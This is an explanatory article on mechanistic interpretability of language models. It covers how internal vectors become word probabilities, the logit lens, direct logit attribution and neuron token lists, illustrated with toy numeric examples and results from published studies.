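# Whether internal representations in language models can be read as adjustments to output word probabilities

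## How a language model turns internal vectors into word probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To produce a sentence, it picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. To get from the text to the probabilities, the model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what these numbers stand for, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out afterwards what they do.

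One popular method uses the model's own last step, which multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every word. Researchers can apply the same multiplication to a vector from anywhere inside the model and list the highest-scoring words. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, did this for single neurons of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, and one neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Whether this neuron makes words about food and drink more likely, as the list suggests, and whether that is its function, depends on how the model computes its scores and what else its vectors do before the last step.

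### From text to scores

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A table called the embedding matrix holds one vector for each token, and the computation starts from that vector. According to *VASAE* (2026), GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers.

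The starting vector is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each layer takes the stream as input (called reading), computes something from it and adds the result back (called writing). A layer writes through its attention heads and its feed-forward layer, or MLP, which consists of neurons. "Component" refers to any attention head, MLP or neuron.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head compares the current vector with the vectors at that position and earlier ones to produce weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to take a weighted average of information drawn from those vectors, multiplies the result by its own matrix, and adds the product to the stream. Separate groups of the head's parameters determine how much weight each position gets and what information the head carries over from it.

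A neuron works at a single position and has an input vector and an output vector. To compute the neuron's activation, the model multiplies the stream by the input vector, entry by entry, sums the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. It then scales the output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in every layer. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), many newer models have an extra gating step in the feed-forward layer, and most bring in word order inside the attention heads instead of adding it to the starting vector. Heads and feed-forward layers still add their outputs to a shared stream.

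After the last layer, the model normalises the stream by dividing the vector by a measure of its size and multiplying each entry by a learned constant. The unembedding matrix has one row of numbers for each token. The model multiplies each token's row by the normalised vector, entry by entry, and sums the products to get that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

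### A model with three numbers

Ignoring normalisation for now, suppose the stream has three numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, with the rows cat (1, 0, 0), dog (0, 1, 0) and fish (−1, −1, 0). If the stream ends at (2, 1, 0), cat's logit is 2×1 + 1×0 + 0×0 = 2, dog's is 1 and fish's is −3. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, which sum to 10.16, so cat's probability is 7.39/10.16, or about 0.73.

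| Final state | Logits (cat, dog, fish) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1, −3 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 |
| (2, 1, 0) + (0, 2, 0) | 2, 3, −5 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.0002 |
| (2, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 3) | 2, 1, −3 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 102, 101 and 97 would give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and −3, because the extra 100 multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. Cat is 2.7 times as likely as dog because its logit is higher by 1. If a component adds (0, 2, 0) to the logits, dog's logit goes from 1 below cat's to 1 above it, and dog becomes 2.7 times as likely as cat.

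This has a consequence that is easy to miss when looking at a list of favoured words. A vector can raise a token's logit and still make the token less likely. Adding (1, 3, 0) to the first state lifts cat from 2 to 3, but dog goes from 1 to 4, and cat's probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27. If s(w) is the amount that an addition gives to the logit of token w, the exact rule is

new p(w) = old p(w) × e^s(w) / A,

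where A is the average of e^s over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the old probabilities. A token gains only if its own e^s beats that average. Geva and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant and say that a positive score raises a token's probability, which is a convenient simplification but not strictly true.

Under this rule, the same vector can also have very different effects on probability in different texts. Adding (0, 2, 0) to a state of (10, 1, 0), where cat is already almost certain, raises dog's probability from roughly 0.0001 to 0.0009. Dog's logit still rises by 2 relative to cat's, as before. A vector therefore fixes the change in the odds between tokens, while the change in probability depends on what the rest of the model has already added to the stream.

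In the bottom row of the table, adding (0, 0, 3) changes no logits, because every token's vector has a zero in third place. The 3 is still in the stream, though, and a neuron in any later layer can respond to it if its input vector is (0, 0, 1).

Real models appear to have spare dimensions that layers can use to pass information to one another. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed the embedding and unembedding matrices of several models and found that, in those with long vectors, both matrices mostly used a small fraction of the available dimensions. Layers should have a great need for the remaining space, because a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream.

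### Why the scores are a sum

Each component only adds to the stream, so the last vector is the starting embedding plus everything the components have written at that position. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built their framework on this fact. They also showed that a layer's attention output can be split into a sum of contributions from single heads. The usual description joins the heads' outputs together and multiplies them by one matrix, but the result is identical if each head's output is multiplied by its own block of that matrix and added separately.

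Write x for the last vector, e for the embedding, a₁, a₂ and so on for the outputs of the heads, and m₁, m₂ and so on for those of the feed-forward layers. Then

x = e + a₁ + a₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …

Multiplying a token's row by a sum gives the same answer as multiplying it by each part and then summing. If u is the token's row, with the learned constants of the final normalisation folded in, and σ is the size by which the model divides, the logit is

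logit = (u·e + u·a₁ + u·a₂ + … + u·m₁ + u·m₂ + …) / σ.

Each term is one component's contribution to that token's score. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents this decomposition as a tool for finding which components are responsible for a prediction. The embedding also has a term, which can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

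The value of σ depends on the whole vector, and therefore on every component at once, so the logits are linear in the layers' outputs only if σ is held at the value it had in the actual run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) works through the algebra for a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. Older models such as GPT-2 use a variant, layer normalisation, that also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. Subtracting the average is a linear operation, so the logits are still linear when σ is held fixed.

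Holding σ fixed doesn't change which tokens a given component favours, because σ divides every logit alike, but σ does affect how confident the prediction is. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found that, for number comparisons in GPT-2, readings through the unembedding matrix that ignored normalisation gave the same picture as altering the path from a component to the logits. Removing a component altogether changes σ, which rescales all the remaining terms. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimated that this rescaling alone makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution, on average across many layers. Models without normalisation don't have this problem, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extended its removal to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

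The sum runs over what each component wrote. Treating it as a sum over separate routes from input to output is an error, which a commenter corrected in a forum discussion of *The residual expansion*. The routes can't be separated this way because components are non-linear. Suppose the toy model has a late neuron whose activation is the third number of the stream minus 2, or zero if that is negative. Two earlier components each write (0, 0, 1.5). Either one alone leaves the activation at zero, but together they bring the third number to 3 and the activation to 1. There is no unique way to divide that activation between the two components.

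### Three claims

When researchers say that an internal vector "is" an adjustment to word probabilities, they may mean any of the following.

(a) Everything a component writes at a position adds to the final scores there.

(b) The tokens that a representation directly favours tell us what it does.

(c) Its effect on the next token is all there is to it.

Claim (a) is true by construction, apart from normalisation. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked the sum in two recent open models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. For each prompt, they added up every component's contribution to the logit gap between the right answer and its rival, then compared the total with the gap the model actually produced. The average error was 0.045 nats in Qwen and 0.048 in SmolLM3, where one nat is a difference of 1 between two logits. They used the result to check their calculations and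 correctly called it an identity, since it would hold whether or not anyone understood the model.

Geva and colleagues put the idea behind (b) in their paper's title, which describes feed-forward layers as "promoting concepts" in the vocabulary. Others have since extended the idea to features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active parts at a time. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) treats a feature's twenty highest-scoring tokens as "a faithful explanation of the feature's role".

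However, (a) does not support (b). Multiplying the unembedding matrix by any vector produces one number per token, so every vector has a list of top tokens. For example, a vector picked at random in the toy example, (−0.3, 0.8, 2.1), scores −0.3 for cat, 0.8 for dog and −0.5 for fish. It looks like a "dog" vector, even though most of its length lies in the third direction, which does not affect any token's score.

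Geva and colleagues measured how far this can mislead a human reader. They asked graduate students in language processing to look at the 30 top tokens of each sampled output vector and mark any pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. In GPT-2, the students tied 37% of the top tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. Counting only patterns of meaning, the figures were 24.9% and 4%. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia articles, the students tied 55.1% of the top tokens to a concept for real vectors and 22.7% for random ones. These gaps support (b), since real output vectors line up with the vocabulary far better than noise does. But the students still found some patterns in noise, and none of these percentages measures whether the model's behaviour follows the list.

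A more recent example comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to the stream to push a model's output towards some concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared directions that five methods had found for the same target, programming with dates, in the model Qwen3-8B. Projecting each direction onto the vocabulary gave a list of top tokens. One direction's list included "=datetime" and ".strftime", while two others had "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". The paper notes that such projections do not directly measure how token probabilities change during generation.

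### Direct and indirect effects

A component can affect the logits directly or through later components, and a list of tokens does not capture all of these effects. McGrath and colleagues define the effects by intervention. The total effect is the change in the logits when a component's output is replaced with something else, such as zeros or its output on another text, and everything downstream is recomputed. The direct effect is the change when the output is replaced but all other components keep their original values. The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its original output but later components take the values they would have had after the replacement.

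In the toy example, suppose the stream is (2, 0, 0) and a component writes (0, 1, 3). This directly adds 1 to dog's logit. The late neuron from before now has an activation of 1, so if its output vector is (0, 2, 0), it adds another 2. The total effect on dog relative to cat is 3. The component's token list, with dog at the top, correctly indicates that dog gains on cat, but reflects only a third of the effect. If the neuron's output vector is instead (2, 0, 0), cat gains 2 through the neuron while dog gains 1 directly, so the component makes dog less likely relative to cat even though its token list is the same.

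Multiplying a vector by the unembedding matrix measures only its direct effect on the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the logit lens, which applies the matrix to the whole stream at an intermediate layer, cannot capture what happens when later layers respond, and that measuring this requires an intervention. According to *PatchLens* (2026), information that a model uses downstream may not appear among the top tokens.

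The word-based reading is still persuasive because every change in the logits must finally come through some component's direct effect. The network's whole effect on its next prediction can therefore be expressed as adjustments to token scores. Neurons in the last feed-forward layer have only direct effects, because no later layer follows them, so claims (b) and (c) both hold for them once normalisation is set aside. For earlier components, both claims are empirical questions. A large indirect effect counts against (b), because the tokens a component favours directly may then be a small or misleading part of what it does. Claim (c) can also fail because a component may help predict a word several positions later. What it writes at one position has no direct effect on later predictions, but attention heads can carry that information forward.

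The evidence so far suggests that how directly a layer affects the output depends a good deal on its depth. McGrath and colleagues removed layers one at a time while their model completed 1,209 factual statements. Removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect on the answer, while the effects of very late layers were almost entirely direct. Describing an early layer by the tokens it favours therefore captures only a small part of its influence.

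Even late in the network, the split between effects that reach the output scores directly and effects that pass through later components can vary between models. Gao and Gao studied prompts that label sentences with made-up words, such as "foo" for pleasant remarks and "bar" for complaints, and leave the last label for the model to fill in. In Qwen3-4B they identified twenty heads that fetch the right label from earlier in the prompt. They replaced these heads' outputs with those from a prompt in which one example sentence had been swapped for one of the opposite class. This moved the answer by 1.08 nats, compared with 1.80 nats for changing the prompt itself. When they also froze the inputs to the last six layers, so that those layers could not react to the change, 0.39 nats remained. Roughly a third of the heads' effect therefore went straight to the scores, and the rest passed through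 later components. In Llama-3.2-3B, freezing the late layers in the same way did not reduce the effect.

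## Reading a whole hidden state with the output matrix

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream partway through the network. This gives the prediction the model would make if its computation ended there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 forum post *interpreting GPT*. Much of what people believe about the middle layers of language models comes from the logit lens, for example that they form an early guess and refine it, or that they work in English whatever the language of the prompt.

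### The procedure

The first step is to run the model on a text and save the residual stream at one position after some layer. Researchers call this vector a hidden state. The rest repeats the model's own last step: normalise, multiply by the unembedding matrix W and apply softmax. For a hidden state h,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)).

Applying the output matrix to the hidden state after every layer gives a series of predictions, which can be used to track a token's probability or its rank (1 for the highest score). Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this method, the logit lens, is equivalent to having the remaining layers add nothing to the hidden state.

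Suppose that the toy model with three numbers has three layers, which produce these states (again without normalisation):

| After layer | State | Cat | Dog | Fish | Rank of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.5, 3) | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 2 |
| 2 | (1.5, 1, 3) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 1 |

Cat starts in second place and leads from layer 2 onwards. As before, the 3 in the hidden state's third coordinate doesn't affect these scores, even if a later layer uses it.

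The result depends partly on whether the lens keeps the bias, a fixed learned vector that GPT-2 adds in its final normalisation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that this bias favours common words. In GPT-2 small, the amount it adds to a word's logit has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency in the training text. They also measured how far the model's average predictions were from those frequencies, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Removing the bias raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in GPT-2 XL. A lens that keeps the bias therefore favours common words by the same amount whatever the hidden state, and this matters most in small models. Dropping the bias shows more clearly what the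 state itself contributes, but the reading at the last layer then no longer matches the model's output. Models such as Llama-2 use a simpler normalisation that has no bias.

Another easy mistake is to normalise the last layer twice, because common software returns its hidden state already normalised. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, report that an earlier version of their paper contained this error. With the error, the top token matched the model's actual top token in only 16–88% of test cases, depending on the model. After the correction, it matched in 96–100%.

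The position matters because each hidden state leads to a prediction of the next token. Studies of short answers usually read the last token of the prompt, since the answer comes next. For text without a fixed answer, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, 2026) used five consecutive positions starting at the middle of the prompt.

The same word can begin with different tokens. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) added up the probabilities of every token that could start the target word. For "flower", they counted "f", "fl", "flow" and the whole word, with and without a space in front. This catches the word however the model splits it, but some of the probability on "f" may belong to other words.

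### Refining a guess

Nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, as it processed the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The earliest layers gave either nonsense or simple guesses of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better guesses. After "model with 175", for example, the top guess was "million" for several layers and then became a comma, though the real text continued with "billion". After "an aut", the top guess changed from "oreceptor" to "oregressive". In most cases, the final top guess already ranked near the top by the middle layers.

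The input token was almost never the top guess, even after the first layer. Nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from early layers that resembled the input to late layers that resembled the output. Readers of the post suggested also measuring the distance from the input, and the added plots made the break from the input look less sharp. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, out of about 50,000.

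One example in the post already showed a limit of the method. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the first "plasma" to copy it, and the lens did not show that record. The post warned that hidden states probably contain other information that token scores do not show.

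The lens could have failed, because each layer could rotate the vector arbitrarily without losing information, and the unembedding matrix would then produce gibberish until the final layer. Nostalgebraist attributed its success to layers adding to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same coordinates throughout. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

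Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) measured this refinement in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, using a tuned lens, which has a trained correction for each layer, on four models with Wikipedia text. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Nearly 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. On average, determiners such as "the" became the top prediction at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs at about layer 20.

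It is less clear whether the model is really guessing in these early layers. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, so when a hidden state holds little useful information, the lens can do no better than predict common words. Gupta and colleagues trained a lens that updated on the most frequent token a thousand times less often, and common words still dominated. This makes a simple bias in the lens unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the early layers already favor "the" or don't yet favor any word.

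Their evidence for the later stages is stronger because it includes an intervention. In multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and later layers determined which letter ranked first. The team then took hidden states from a different task, judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, and copied them into the multiple-choice run. The model still answered with a letter if they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it after the transition they had seen with the lens.

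### Where the lens breaks down

The lens always returns tokens, but these are not always words. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) counted, for 2,398 sentence beginnings, how many of the top ten tokens at each layer appeared in an English word list. In GPT-2 small, the share was fairly high throughout, with a dip just before the last layer. In Pythia-160M, it was very low in the early layers, then rose and levelled off around layer 10 of 13. In RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, the share was high in the early and late layers, but the middle layers produced mostly rare character strings or punctuation.

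For a sentence about the ecosystem of Easter Island, the top token at one early layer of Pythia was "}})$", while at an early layer of GPT-2 it was "the". This is probably because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, whereas Pythia has a separate matrix for each. Word-like readings can also be uninformative. Late in GPT-2, the top tokens for this sentence were still largely words such as "the", "a", "an" and "this", and none related to what had harmed the island.

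The lens works poorly in most layers of some models. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Taken literally, this would mean the model expected every word to repeat. Nostalgebraist had tried running GPT-Neo's last layer on the hidden state before reading it, which helped only partly.

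A lens can be systematically biased even when its output is readable. Its early predictions can be wrong about a particular sentence, but averaged over many sentences, they should give each word about the same probability as the model's final predictions do. Belrose and colleagues compared the two averages over a large sample of text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

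Part of this bias comes from ignoring what later layers usually add. If the last layer of the toy model added (0, 2, 0) in every text, a lens placed before it would always underrate dog relative to cat by two logits, making the ratio of dog's probability to cat's about 7 times too small. Dog's rise at the last layer would then not depend on the text. Hidden states also tend to have very large values in a few dimensions that differ between layers, and the directions that carry information drift with depth.

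This drift affects the middle layers most. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which a model continued a line about the best of times with "worst". The raw lens showed noise until layer 9, while a tuned lens showed the first signs of the answer six layers earlier. Unreadable layers are therefore weak evidence that a model has not started computing the answer.

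### English words in the middle layers

The best-known use of the lens is in studying multilingual models. Wendler and colleagues tested the common assumption that a model trained mostly on English translates a foreign prompt into English, finds the answer and translates it back. They used Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts gave four French words with Chinese translations, then asked the model to translate a fifth French word, such as "fleur". Other prompts asked it to repeat a word or fill in a gap in a sentence. They chose Chinese words that were a single token and had a single-token English translation, so that they could read both words' probabilities directly.

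In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary up to layer 40. From layer 41 to 70, the English word ("flower") was the most likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The order was the same in smaller Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, and for German, French and Russian. The exception was the task of repeating a Chinese word, where the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word from the start.

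The result could mean that the model predicts the English word and then translates it, or that it represents a concept that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. Wendler and colleagues preferred the second explanation because of a measurement they called token energy, which is how closely a hidden state lines up with the rows of the unembedding matrix, relative to how closely those rows line up with one another. Token energy stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of the state therefore pointed in directions that had little effect on the scores, even while the lens gave English a high probability.

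The softmax helps explain how both can be true. A lead of 3 logits makes one word 20 times as likely as another, so a small logit advantage for English words can look like near-certainty. The probabilities do not measure how much of the state represents "flower".

Later experiments mostly support the idea that models use language-neutral concepts that lean towards English, though they disagree about how large a role English plays. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) copied hidden states between translation prompts with different languages and different words, and concluded that the models represent concepts separately from language. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that English versions of words that carry meaning appeared first in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences. They also found that steering worked better with directions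 computed from English text than from text in the prompt's language, which suggests that the lean towards English affects behaviour.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, traced the order in which these signals appear in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They took a hidden state from the end of a prompt that the model translated well and copied it into a prompt that it translated badly. When the first prompt asked for English, copying the state switched the output to English from layers 15–16 onwards. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well until layer 17, when a state from the same sentence gained a clear advantage. A signal for a specific language other than English appeared around layer 24. The same order appeared in two other models. At layer 16, the state favours English but does not yet supply the content of the sentence, so the signal cannot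 come from an English translation of the answer.

How strong the English phase looks also depends on the method used to read the hidden states. Bayazit and colleagues read the same states with a raw lens, a tuned lens and a third method that ignores the vocabulary and finds the language whose typical hidden states are most similar. In later layers, the raw lens gave much more weight to English, while the other two favoured the language of the task. None of the three is clearly right. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because fitting it to the final output could hide a real English phase, and the third method may detect the language of the prompt instead of the language in which the model is preparing its answer.

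English is a common default, but its strength also varies with the training data. Bayazit and colleagues found a weaker English phase in Aya-23 and Apertus, which are more multilingual than Llama-2. *OpenSeal* (2026) tracked two 7-billion-parameter models through training on a Chinese gap-filling task and found an English phase around layer 24, followed by Chinese, at successive checkpoints. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a model trained to reason in Japanese showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers, while the related models Qwen-3 and Swallow showed many Chinese ones.

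Models also seem to default to the Latin alphabet. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite words from one non-Latin script in another. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the lens showed the Latin pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" before the Devanagari characters appeared. Across five models, such pieces appeared regularly in the last ten layers. The team analysed only those layers because readings from earlier ones can be unreliable.

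Gurgurov and colleagues also found five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that control the script. Replacing these heads' outputs throughout a response with those from a Devanagari prompt turned Latin output into Devanagari every time. The experiment doesn't show whether the model needs the intermediate Latin pieces to produce the other script. They treat the lens readings as evidence of what can be decoded and don't claim that the readings reveal a cause.

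### Readable words that the model may not use

The same caution applies to every result from the lens alone. A token near the top of the list shows that the hidden state lines up with that token's row in the unembedding matrix, but later layers may build on this alignment, ignore it or, as *PatchLens* notes, overwrite it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the method correlational for this reason. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, also observes that a low lens score does not rule out recovering the answer from that layer by other means.

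Ruscio and Thompson show that an answer can be readable in a model's middle layers but fail to reach the output. They asked models factual questions and examined the cases where the model did not rank the right answer's first token highest. They counted the answer as readable if, at its strongest point in the middle layers, it scored higher than up to eight wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. The right answer was readable in a substantial share of these failures. To check that this did not depend on the raw lens, they repeated the test with a tuned lens and a trained classifier, and still found many such cases.

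They then edited the final hidden state so that the right token received as much support as it typically does when the model succeeds. This edit ranked the right token first in the majority of failures in most of the models, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

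## Measuring what each component adds to a word's score

Direct logit attribution splits a word's logit into the amount contributed by each component, such as an attention head or neuron. It can show which component changed a prediction, whereas the logit lens can show only the layer at which the prediction changed. A related method needs no input text and uses a neuron's fixed weights to list the words whose logits the neuron tends to raise.

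### Dividing up the gap between two words

Probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so researchers usually attribute the gap between the right answer and a rival. If c is the vector that a component writes at the last position, and u_A and u_B are the unembedding rows of the two tokens, then

share of c = c · (u_A − u_B) / σ,

where σ, the size by which the final normalisation divides, is again frozen at its value in the actual run.

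Suppose the toy model's final stream is (5, −1, 1). The average of the squared entries is 9, so σ is 3. The rows for cat and dog are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their difference is (1, −1, 0).

| Component | Writes | Product with (1, −1, 0) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Head A | (6, 0, −1) | 6 | 2 |
| Head B | (0, −3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Late MLP | (−2, 1, 0) | −3 | −1 |
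| Total | (5, −1, 1) | 6 | 2 |

Cat's score is 2 logits higher than dog's, which makes cat 7.4 times as likely. Head A supplies most of this lead, and the late MLP reduces it. Head B adds nothing to cat's score and increases the lead only by lowering dog's score. If we compared cat with fish instead, whose row is (−1, −1, 0), head B's contribution to cat's lead would be −1, because its output raises fish's score.

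Whether a component counts as helping or hurting a word can therefore depend on what that word is compared with. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) compared the right answer with the average of the two most likely wrong ones. McGrath and colleagues subtracted the average logit of the whole vocabulary instead.

Using a single token's raw logit is riskier, especially after removing a component, because the change in σ usually inflates all the logits together. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared the drop in the predicted token's raw logit with the drop in its lead over the next-highest logit. In some models, the two measures gave opposite directions for the effect up to 45% of the time.

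Percentages can also mislead, because most contributions cancel. Oskin trained a model with the design of GPT-2 small and counted every neuron and every channel of every attention head as a component, for a total of 46,080. For a typical confident prediction, the 53 largest contributions added up to 90% of the net score, but it took 23,971 components to reach 90% of the total when signs were ignored. Contributions against the predicted token added up to about 20 times the net score in this model, and a median of seven times across 18 models. A claim that a head "supplies 30% of the answer" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the percentage is of the net score or of the total with signs ignored. The components outside the top 53 may still be active, since their contributions could be large but cancel.

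### Token lists for fixed weights

Attribution has to be computed on a particular text, because a component's output changes from text to text. For a neuron, only the activation changes, since its output vector is fixed once training ends. Geva and colleagues therefore split a neuron's effect on a token into the activation and a static score, which is the dot product of the output vector and the token's row. Projecting the neuron's weights onto the vocabulary ranks tokens by the static score alone, so the list is the same for every text and doesn't show when the neuron is active.

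A token list doesn't show whether a component raises or lowers the scores of the words on it. In the older models for which researchers developed this method, activations were positive or only slightly negative. Many newer models multiply the output of a gate by a second number that can have either sign. If a neuron's output vector raises the score of "dog" when the activation is positive, an activation of −2 lowers it. Among the gated models that Oskin tested, nearly half of the components carrying a prediction had negative activations. Interpreting a token list from such a model therefore requires checking the sign of the activation on the text in question.

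Interest in these lists grew out of a comparison with computer memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron's input vector as a key that matches patterns in the text, and its output vector as a value that holds a prediction of what comes next. The paper tested both parts of this description on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles.

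To study the keys, graduate students read the 25 passages that most activated each of ten sampled neurons per layer, looking for patterns that at least three of the passages shared. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 on, they were more often about meaning, such as describing television shows.

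The evidence for the values was weaker. The team checked whether the top token in each neuron's list was the next word in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The link is real, but the top token did not match for the great majority of neurons.

The match was better for neurons whose lists strongly favoured one token. Of the 100 neurons with the most lopsided lists, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 had at least one match among their 50 most activating passages. The top token for one neuron in layer 15 was "each", and 68% of its 50 passages continued with that word, for example after "bees and wasps resemble". But in at least 68% of cases, a layer's combined output had a top token that was not the top token of any single neuron in it.

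These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one small model. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and the 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues still use the key-value description.

### From next words to concepts

In the 2022 follow-up study, Geva and colleagues used a less demanding test. They had students look for shared concepts in the lists, in the annotation task already described, instead of checking the lists against the next word. The students found concepts at all depths. Depending on the layer, they tied 20–65% of the top tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 40–70% in the Wikipedia model. The study scored tokens and did not count interpretable neurons, but the average neuron had 1.1 concepts in GPT-2 and 1.5 in the Wikipedia model.

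The two studies measured different things in early layers: one found that the lists often looked coherent, and the other found that they almost never predicted the next word. Both can be true, because a neuron may write a vector that lines up with words for food without being active just before such words, and later layers may use that vector for some other purpose. A coherent list is therefore weaker evidence about a neuron's function than a match between the list and the texts that activate the neuron.

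Adding neurons together made the lists harder to read. When the students looked at the output of a whole feed-forward layer in GPT-2 and ignored common function words and punctuation, they tied only 11.8% of the top tokens to a concept, below the 16% they had found for random vectors.

The strongest evidence in the 2022 study came from an intervention. The team searched for GPT-2 neurons whose lists included words such as "safe" and "thank", picked ten of these neurons by hand and fixed their activations at a high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, this reduced the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8%, a cut of almost half. Blocking a list of banned words cut the share by only a fifth. The intervention also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 21.7 to 25.3.

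Later layers could respond to the change, so this test measured the neurons' total effect, and for these ten the direction of that effect matched the lists. The choice of neurons mattered a great deal, since toxic completions fell only to 52.7% when the team picked ten with the help of an automatic toxicity score.

A second application provides less evidence about the token lists. It used the ten most influential neurons in each layer of the Wikipedia model to guess when the top prediction had stopped changing, so that the model could skip its remaining layers. This reduced computation by 20%, and the early prediction matched the final one 94.1% of the time. But the rule grouped neurons by the similarity of their output vectors and did not use the words they favoured. The result shows that active neurons carry information about whether the prediction has settled, which would be useful even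 if all the token lists were meaningless.

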